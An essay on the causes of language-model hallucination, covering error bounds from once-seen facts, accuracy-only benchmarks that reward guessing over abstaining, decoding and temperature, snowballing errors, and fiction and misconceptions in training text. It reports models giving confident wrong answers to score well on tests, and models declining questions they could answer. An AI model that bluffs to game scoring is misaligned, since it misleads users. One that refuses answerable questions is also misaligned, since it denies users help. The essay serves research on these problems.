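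In an extreme case, the bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the right one. It mislabels all the valid items, which are half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.5. No string is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

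The bound works in only one direction. When err_iiv is low, the right-hand side is small or negative, so the bound guarantees nothing about how accurate the model's writing is.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound would be useless if δ were large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose a model gives too little total probability to the strings above the threshold. Multiplying their probabilities by a common factor slightly above 1, and shrinking the rest to match, would lower the average penalty −log q that training minimises. The slope of the penalty with respect to that factor has size exactly δ. So if δ is not zero, training has not finished, provided that the model is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

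Calibration is a weak condition, because a program that gave all strings the same probability would satisfy it without any knowledge of the language. There is also some direct evidence that pretrained models meet it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after post-training.

The argument doesn't depend on the transformer design, on writing one token at a time, or on bad data. Falsehoods in the training text would be expected to make matters worse, but what models do with falsehoods and fiction is a separate question. Van Deemter and Reiter's coughing patient was a single example of a false sentence produced from true text, and the bound extends the point to the general case.

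Kalai and colleagues extend the proof to models that respond to prompts. Which outputs are valid (V) and which are errors (E) then depends on the prompt, so a sentence that is valid in a requested short story can be an error in a biography.

### Facts that appear once

Applying the bound requires knowing when err_iiv will be high. Spelling has patterns, so a model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and will rarely get it wrong. But learning a million people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next one, because birthdays follow no pattern.

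Kalai and Vempala had already studied such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication date of Stephen King's *The Shining*, because no rule determines that it must have been 1977. Kalai and Vempala's result does not cover systematic facts, which follow from rules, as the sums in an arithmetic book do.

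Their method comes from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, in a paper on the populations of species. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has netted only once. The estimated chance that her next butterfly will belong to a new species is 20/100. Catching many species only once suggests that there are many others she hasn't caught yet.

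The same applies to facts in a collection of text. If the collection mentions birthdays 100 times, with 80 mentions of Einstein's and 20 from obituaries of different people, the once-seen share is 20 per cent of mentions. About a fifth of further mentions would be of somebody new, so a calibrated model has to assign some probability to those people's birthdays without knowing the dates.

Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should be wrong on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This would hold even if the model memorised all 20 obituaries, because the errors would fall on people who never appeared in the text. The obituaries serve only to estimate how many such people there are.

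The full statement has some small print. With N training examples and a once-seen share of sr, at least 99 per cent of the time

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. At a million examples the third term is about 0.12, which takes away more than half of a 20 per cent share. At a billion it is about 0.005. With a billion examples and δ = 0.01, a once-seen share of 20 per cent guarantees an error rate of about 18 per cent.

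A much stronger guarantee is impossible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes a simple calibrated procedure that memorises every fact it has seen, guesses evenly among the rest, and errs at close to the once-seen rate. The later version of the argument in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves the same in its supplement for a procedure that can also abstain.

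That second procedure also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. A calibrated model learns how often people abstain on a question, but the writers abstained when they themselves lacked the answer. A woman's relatives know her birthday, so a model that imitates them will supply a date even if it has not learned the right one.

### Testing the once-seen result

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A model hallucinated if it produced a false record, such as one crediting *Dune: Part Two* to Christopher Nolan.

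As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent, half of what the share alone would suggest. This is still consistent with the theory, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. Miao and Kearns found that the proportions varied a good deal between models and data sets, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect rather than a formula for its size.

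They then deliberately made models less well calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of them cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent without loss of accuracy, in the simple models and in transformers that they trained further on short biographies. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. Repetition concentrates a model's probability on facts it has learned well, which leaves less for invented ones. Developers commonly remove duplicates from training text, and this result is a reason to do so more selectively.

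The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2026, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed it. The study is good evidence that the mechanism works as described in small, controlled settings, but it cannot show what share of a chat assistant's errors the mechanism causes.

Invented references suggest that facts seen only once in training leave many of a model's falsehoods unexplained. A published book is usually mentioned repeatedly, on the author's web page, in catalogues and in other people's bibliographies, so few books should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing references, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. This doesn't contradict their result, which is a lower bound on errors and allows for other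 causes, but it leaves the most familiar kind of fabrication without a specific explanation.

Falsehoods may come from a poor model, since a neural network stores titles, for example, less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot use the opening "She lost it" or "He lost it" when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" to follow "completely out of". If both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however often the sentences appear in the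 training text.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wrote that the theorem shows false statements are "mathematically inevitable". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint for general readers, rejects that reading, arguing that models can abstain when uncertain.

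The mathematics supports OpenAI here. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs, and the bound allows this because the program's output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system, which has a calculator and a table of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The bound is a result about base models, and it excludes one that fits the distribution of the text, lacks the information to tell valid strings from errors, and still makes no mistakes.

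Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and others, on a trade-off between consistency and breadth. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The table-and-calculator system is clearly an example of the second. OpenAI also accepts that no model will answer every question correctly, since some questions have no available answer. A model can decline to answer those, but many don't, and the reason still needs explaining.

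### Why a guess never loses

Post-training is the obvious stage at which to teach a model to say "I don't know", and it does reduce hallucination. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers still have an incentive to build models that guess, because most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule "I don't know" always scores 0, whereas a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0.

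When models are scored on accuracy alone, one that abstains whenever it is unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Something close to this happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them.

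Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations and a 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user. "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4. Automatic graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, so a bluff can earn full marks.

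### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and take away t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If a model has a probability c of being right, the expected score of answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The preprint prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) For a model that is 60 per cent confident, a guess is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while under right-or-wrong scoring the same guess is worth +0.6.

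| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a guess at 60 per cent confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, for example in Indian engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose that testers state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and add it to the well-known benchmarks. They think new tests for hallucination would have little effect while developers continue to compete on the old ones.

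The *Nature* paper calls a question with a stated penalty an "open rubric" and reports an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. The experiment compared each model's ordinary answers to SimpleQA with its answers after a simple check. In the check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers didn't agree.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: ordinary | Accuracy, no rule stated: with check | Score, stated penalty of 1: ordinary | Score, stated penalty of 1: with check |
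|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in all four models. A developer who judged it by accuracy would still reject it in each case, but would adopt it for all four if the scoring used a stated penalty of 1.

The check's advantage comes mostly from the penalty for errors. When the experimenters applied a penalty of 1 to the unprompted answers without having told the models about it, the check still scored higher every time. Stating the rule helps separately, because models respond to it. GPT-5's ordinary answers scored 0.05 with a hidden penalty of 1 and 0.18 with a stated one. When GPT-5-mini was told to make its best guess because errors carried no penalty, it stopped abstaining almost entirely and overtook o4-mini,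 by 21.8 per cent to 20.2.

But the four models do not respond enough to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, each model's ordinary answers scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections to the account

The proofs rely on simplifications that Kalai and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They assume that each fact can be written in only one way and that every answer is right, wrong or "I don't know". A biography with one wrong date therefore counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. The framework also cannot handle a question whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. Kalai and colleagues respond to several such objections by arguing that more realistic assumptions would raise the error rate, so a lower bound would still hold. This is a fair response for noisy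 training text, but it doesn't address the biography, where the difficulty is deciding what to count as an error.

Web search reduces hallucination by letting a model look up facts that its training text lacked, such as a birthday. But when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still gives the model an incentive to guess.

Kalai and colleagues show that most popular tests give models an incentive to guess, and they point out that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. But their experiment doesn't establish that the scores cause models to guess, because it varied the prompts and scoring of models that companies had already trained. To establish the cause, researchers would have to post-train copies of one model under the two scoring rules and compare them. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks inside models for what makes them commit to an answer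 when they could abstain. The two explanations are compatible, since training under a bad incentive would have to leave its effects somewhere in the model.

Xing objects to the remedy mainly on commercial grounds, arguing that users want confident answers to any question and that a system that estimates its own uncertainty needs more computing than one that guesses. The check in the *Nature* experiment, for example, calls the model three times for each question. Developers can partly answer this objection by setting a high confidence threshold where a mistake could kill someone, as with the load limit of a lift, and a lower one where it would do little harm, as with the meaning of an acronym. But Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so developers still have to choose a default. Xing is probably right that the market favours a low one.

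Models can also abstain too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 50 questions to test a system that enforces abstention in three older OpenAI models. Hallucination fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, but two of the models also declined 10 per cent of the questions they had enough information to answer. For those two, a plain instruction to abstain had already reduced hallucination to zero. The test was small, but it shows why scoring needs to reward correct answers as well as penalise wrong ones.

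### Changes to scoring in 2026

Some developers and testers have begun to score models differently. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a "net score" that adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider this an improvement, though not the right threshold for every use.

The firm Artificial Analysis reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. In April 2026, according to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached the highest accuracy yet recorded on the test, 57 per cent, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate must refer only to the questions it failed to answer correctly, which means that on most of those it gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. By November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2%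 Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) was reporting a rate of 4.2 per cent for an unreleased Google model. Developers may be responding to the new figure, as Kalai and colleagues would hope, but two models from different companies are not enough evidence to tell.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam changes the scoring in another way, by measuring how often a model gets easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in December, in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, that the leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4 per cent. The test measures lapses on questions that a model can usually answer, so a model could do well on it and still invent a stranger's birthday.

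## How the choice of each next word affects accuracy

A trained model produces only probabilities for the next word. Decoding is the process of choosing words using those probabilities, and developers can change it without retraining the model. The common advice to keep a model factual by lowering the "temperature", a decoding setting, works only if the model already gives the true continuation the highest probability.

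### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

Suppose a model is writing about a novelist who was born in Leeds. After "She was born in", it gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.6, "London" 0.3 and "York" 0.1. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces "Leeds" every time, while sampling at random from these probabilities produces the wrong town four times in ten.

The temperature T controls how strongly sampling favours the likely tokens. The program divides each token's score z_i by T before it computes the probabilities:

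p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so developers call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. It keeps the smallest set S of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and rescales them:

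new p_i = p_i / Σ_{j in S} p_j for tokens in S, and 0 for all others

| Token | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k sampling is similar to top-p sampling but keeps a fixed number of tokens, k. Developers often combine both with a temperature setting. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a k of 20.

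If a model gave the wrong town, "London", a probability of 0.6 and the right one, "Leeds", 0.3, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the share of draws that produce "London" from 60 to 78 per cent. Greedy decoding would never produce "Leeds". *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, therefore does not count a lower temperature as a way to reduce hallucination.

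### Top-p sampling in early models

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured how decoding, the method of choosing each next word, affects accuracy. Its test, FactualityPrompts, uses true and false opening sentences, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath" and "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol". Five base models, with 126 million to 530 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), continued each sentence.

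The main measure was named-entity error, the share of names and similar items in a continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. A second measure was the share of continuations that another model classified as following from Wikipedia sentences. Both are rough, since a correct name counts as an error if the article omits it. On 200 continuations, named-entity error correlated at −0.77 with one expert's judgements of factuality, but at only −0.46 with the majority view of three annotators.

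Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 produced more errors than greedy decoding at every model size. After true openings, the smallest model had a named-entity error of 63.7 per cent with top-p and 48.6 per cent with greedy decoding. For the largest model, the figures were 33.3 and 20.9 per cent.

However, greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text. Given the lung cancer sentence, the largest model repeatedly wrote the same estimate from the American Cancer Society. This may have made greedy decoding look more accurate than it was in the comparison, because a model that repeats a sentence has fewer chances to introduce a wrong name.

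Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise, factual-nucleus sampling. They reasoned that the start of a sentence can seldom be false. "Samuel Witwer's father is" makes no claim yet, but "a Lutheran minister" completes one, and in this case the model had made it up. Their method therefore lowers the top-p threshold as the sentence proceeds:

p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins. Lee and colleagues tested these settings on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with the following results after true openings:

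| Decoding | Named-entity error | Follows from Wikipedia | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |

The new method kept most of greedy decoding's accuracy with much less repetition. But even greedy decoding produced many errors. For example, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Lowering the temperature could not have corrected this error, because the model already gave the wrong name the highest probability.

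### Temperature in newer models

Temperature seems to matter less when recent assistants answer questions. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 69.7 per cent of factual questions correctly at temperature 0 and 69.4 per cent at 0.5. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found most models almost equally stable at temperatures between 0 and 1, although Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions.

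*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest test. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database of known facts and questioned 35 models about them at four temperatures. Some questions were about people or things the documents never mentioned. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For the shortest documents, the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points.

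Roig also reports that a temperature above 0 gave the fewest invented answers in 53 per cent of combinations, and concludes that setting it to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. The figure does not support this conclusion, because three of the four settings were above 0. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would come out best about 75 per cent of the time, so the result suggests, if anything, a slight advantage for temperature 0.

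Roig's evidence on endless loops is stronger. Given documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14 per cent of its answers at temperature 0 and 2 per cent at temperature 1. As in 2022, greedy decoding could not stop repeating text once repetition became the most probable continuation.

A high temperature may still make longer, freer writing less accurate. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. A model samples many words to write a description, and each could introduce a wrong detail, whereas a short answer may depend on only one or two.

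### How one wrong word leads to others

Each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the model writes "London" in a biography, the next sentence may well describe a childhood by the Thames, because such a text would probably continue that way.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, split equally among prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said it was not and gave its factors as 13 × 745. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

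GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" about 96 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT 98 per cent. A transformer does too little computation per token to test whether a large number is prime, so the first word was often a guess, and the explanation that followed had to support it. GPT-4 got 83 per cent of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60 per cent. In separate sessions, GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent of its false supporting claims as false, and ChatGPT 67 per cent.

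The questions about prime numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because every number in the test was prime. A model that tended to answer "No" would get the original question wrong and then correctly reject the false factor. The questions about senators avoid this problem, because the wrong answer was "Yes" and the correct reply to the follow-up was "No". GPT-4 still recognised 74 per cent of its false claims on those questions.

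Raising the temperature to 0.9 barely changed the error rates. Asking the models to "think step by step" before answering cut the rates to 4 per cent for GPT-4 and 9 per cent for ChatGPT. Both are old models, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in newer ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right, with independent errors, has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, but the models' error rate rose as the task went on.

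To test whether a model's earlier mistakes make its later answers less accurate, Sinha and colleagues replaced its earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The conversation was the same length each time, so length could not explain the difference. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason before answering were mostly unaffected.

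Snowballing may not explain every error late in a long text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) sets out two other possible causes. A long text may be harder for a model to keep track of, or the model may use its most reliable facts first and then run out of them. Either could make a biography less accurate towards the end, even if it named the right town at the start.

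### Reasoning before answering

Developers now train many models to write out reasoning before they answer. This helps with questions that need calculation, such as those about prime numbers, and also with simple facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded and reversed questions about it. For example, a model might be able to name the venue of Oasis's first gig but not the band that first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning and 11 to 12 per cent with it.

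Reasoning also made the models' answers more consistent, so the improvement did not come from trying a wider variety of answers. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two other causes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. Recalling related facts helped further. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the kings in order.

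The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When all the facts in the reasoning were correct, 41.4 per cent of final answers were right, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference shrank but did not disappear. This is weaker evidence of snowballing than Sinha's experiment, because nobody inserted the false facts, and a single gap in the model's knowledge could have caused both mistakes.

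### Comparing several answers

Random sampling can also help to find errors, because a model that is guessing tends to change its answer from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "She was born in Leeds" and "Leeds was her birthplace" counted together. Two answers belonged in one group if each implied the other, as judged by a language model. They then computed

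SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in group c. If six of ten answers give London, three Leeds and one York, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten agree, it is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Chance would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version based only on wording. It also worked on biographies, once the researchers turned each claim into questions and sampled new answers to them.

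Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next. If the model wrongly answers "London" ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that stayed the same in a greedy answer and 15 sampled ones. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, at detecting those that did not. Larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many that stayed the same.

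How many errors count as consistent depends partly on the temperature. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5. If a model gives a wrong town a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, all 15 samples will agree on the wrong town about 83 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 21 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Some of the errors they counted as consistent might therefore have looked like guesses at a higher temperature. Asking a different model may reveal more of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

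### How much decoding can cause or cure

Decoding made a large difference to the accuracy of the base models of 2022. Lee and colleagues also trained their largest model further on Wikipedia, putting the article's title in front of each sentence and giving more weight to the ends of sentences. With top-p sampling, this training reduced the model's named-entity error from 33.3 to 18.3 per cent. Greedy decoding without the extra training reduced it to 20.9 per cent, but produced a good deal of repetition.

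In Roig's tests of newer models, by contrast, the best and worst models differed by more than 70 percentage points in accuracy, while adjusting the temperature rarely changed a model's accuracy by more than 3 points. Randomness in choosing each word is probably a minor source of error in short answers from a current assistant. It may matter more in long texts and for small models.

Decoding cannot supply information that the model lacks, such as the birthdays Kalai and colleagues discuss, which the model never learned. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, is as likely to get such a date wrong as a random draw is. But it gives the same wrong date each time, which hides the fact that the model was guessing.

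When a model is guessing at a date, sampling several answers can expose the guess, and a system can then abstain or look the date up. Reasoning can recover a fact that the model has stored but fails to produce directly. Neither method helps much when a model has firmly learned something false. Tan and colleagues suspect that common misconceptions in the training text cause some of the errors that models repeat every time.

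## What models learn from fiction and from text labelled false

Pretraining text includes novels, which aren't meant to be believed, as well as misconceptions that their writers mostly believed. Training penalizes prediction errors in the same way for both, so a model has to rely on clues in the text to treat them differently. In experiments so far, though, a claim's plausibility has affected what models learn more than a label calling the claim false.

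### What novels add

Developers have trained language models on novels since 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels. Fiction made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training text of Meta's LLaMA. Many engineers believe that novels cover an unusually wide range of social situations and ways of talking, but few have tested what a model gains from them.

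In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so they hid words one at a time in passages that were in neither version's training data and counted the correct predictions.

| Test passages | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
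|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

Even on Wikipedia passages, the version trained with novels was better at a couple of dozen words, many of them pronouns such as "you", "she" and "him", and others verbs such as "could", "would", "know" and "want". It was worse at names, including Michelle and Ronnie. This makes sense if novels teach a model how people talk and how to keep track of them in a text, but not which real person a name belongs to.

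The second version was trained on a quarter less Wikipedia, which could by itself explain the drop from 65 to 63 per cent, so the drop doesn't show that fiction damages factual knowledge. BERT is also old and very small, with about 110 million parameters, and it does not write from left to right as chat assistants do.

Roland and So got both versions to write anyway, by repeatedly hiding and replacing random words. About three quarters of the second version's sentences read like lines from a novel, although novels made up only a quarter of its training text. The first version, which was trained without novels, wrote like an encyclopedia, but one of its sentences reported elections to India's Lok Sabha in 1902, half a century before that chamber existed. This fits the argument of Kalai and his colleagues that a model trained only on true sentences will still produce false ones.

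### Popular misconceptions

An older experiment supports Tan and colleagues' suspicion that some persistent errors come from common misconceptions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects from health and law to superstition. They counted a claim as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" was false. They expected larger models to do worse, because a model that imitates web text better should also imitate its mistakes better.

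The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true answer about glass and reflected light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues then turned a set of questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on these, so the misconceptions had caused the errors, not the form of the questions.

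The best result, from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was 58 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a person who could use the internet. Even 58 per cent flatters the model. Refusals such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful, and they account for most of the prompt's effect:

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 20% | 18% |
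| GPT-3, prompt encouraging truth | 58% | 21% |
| Person | 94% | 87% |

However, Lin and colleagues discarded many draft questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so its scores understate how truthful it would be on an ordinary mix of questions.

A few questions tested fiction directly. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life", it suggested inviting the vampire in and then staking it. In Lewis's terms, this answer is true only with the prefix "In vampire stories …", which the words "in real life" had ruled out. Automatic grading had trouble with fiction too. When a person was asked what ugly ducklings become, they correctly answered that the one in Andersen's fictional tale becomes a swan, but the grading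 model marked this false.

Researchers soon tested four newer systems, and all of them scored higher than GPT-3 but well below humans. The best was WebGPT, which could search the web. Among the largest versions of three of the newer models, truthfulness rose slowly with size. Anthropic's model still became less truthful with size until its developers trained it to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. That suggests the decline came from plain imitation and that later training can reverse it. Post-training is now standard, so it is no longer fair to say that larger models are less truthful. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in the training text.

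### Invented documents

Nobody can be sure how often a misconception or its correction appeared in a model's training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts themselves. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make up 100 events, with people, places and dates, and write about them in the style of news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, social media feeds and corporate documents. They then finetuned (further trained) several Llama and Gemma base models on text in which one document in twenty was invented and the rest were ordinary web pages.

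After training on the documents but not the questions, the models did better on multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models gained more. But they improved almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. The models could not have learned those facts, so part of the gain must have come from something more general, perhaps familiarity with the kinds of names and details that GPT-4o tends to invent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate this general effect from learning the facts themselves.

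The researchers also checked answers to TriviaQA, a set of questions about the real world. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answers less probability as training went on, but the same happened when it trained on web pages alone, so the invented documents caused no visible extra harm. This is only partly reassuring, because the invented events were designed to be unconnected with anything real, and the model could learn them without giving up a true belief.

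The experiment also did not test whether a model can recognise fiction. The documents looked like ordinary web pages, and a human reader would probably have taken the news articles for real news. They would hardly count as fiction on Walton's account, because nothing invited readers to imagine the events rather than believe them.

### Implanting a false claim

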